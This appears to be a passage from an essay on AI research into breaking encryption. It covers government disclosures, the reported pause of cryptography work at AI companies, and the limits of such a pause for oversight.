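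*AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the companies had privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. Government cybersecurity agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Governments already planned to replace vulnerable encryption by deadlines running to 2035, mainly because of quantum computers. The disclosures gave them a reason to move faster, so in this case research on a dangerous target also helped the defenders.

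The government then intervened in the choice of targets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they were making much faster progress than expected on breaking encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and Reuters confirmed that all three had done so. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

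A pause of this kind addresses the problem that a proof checker can't, because it stops a search before there is a result to steal or publish. But defenders may learn of weaknesses later, and companies that did not agree to the pause can carry on. Secrecy also makes it hard for outside mathematicians to judge whether the limits are in the right place. The pause covers research into cryptography, but a system working on class groups or lattices for mathematical reasons could still find a method that breaks encryption. Someone at the company would then have to recognise it among thousands of other results.
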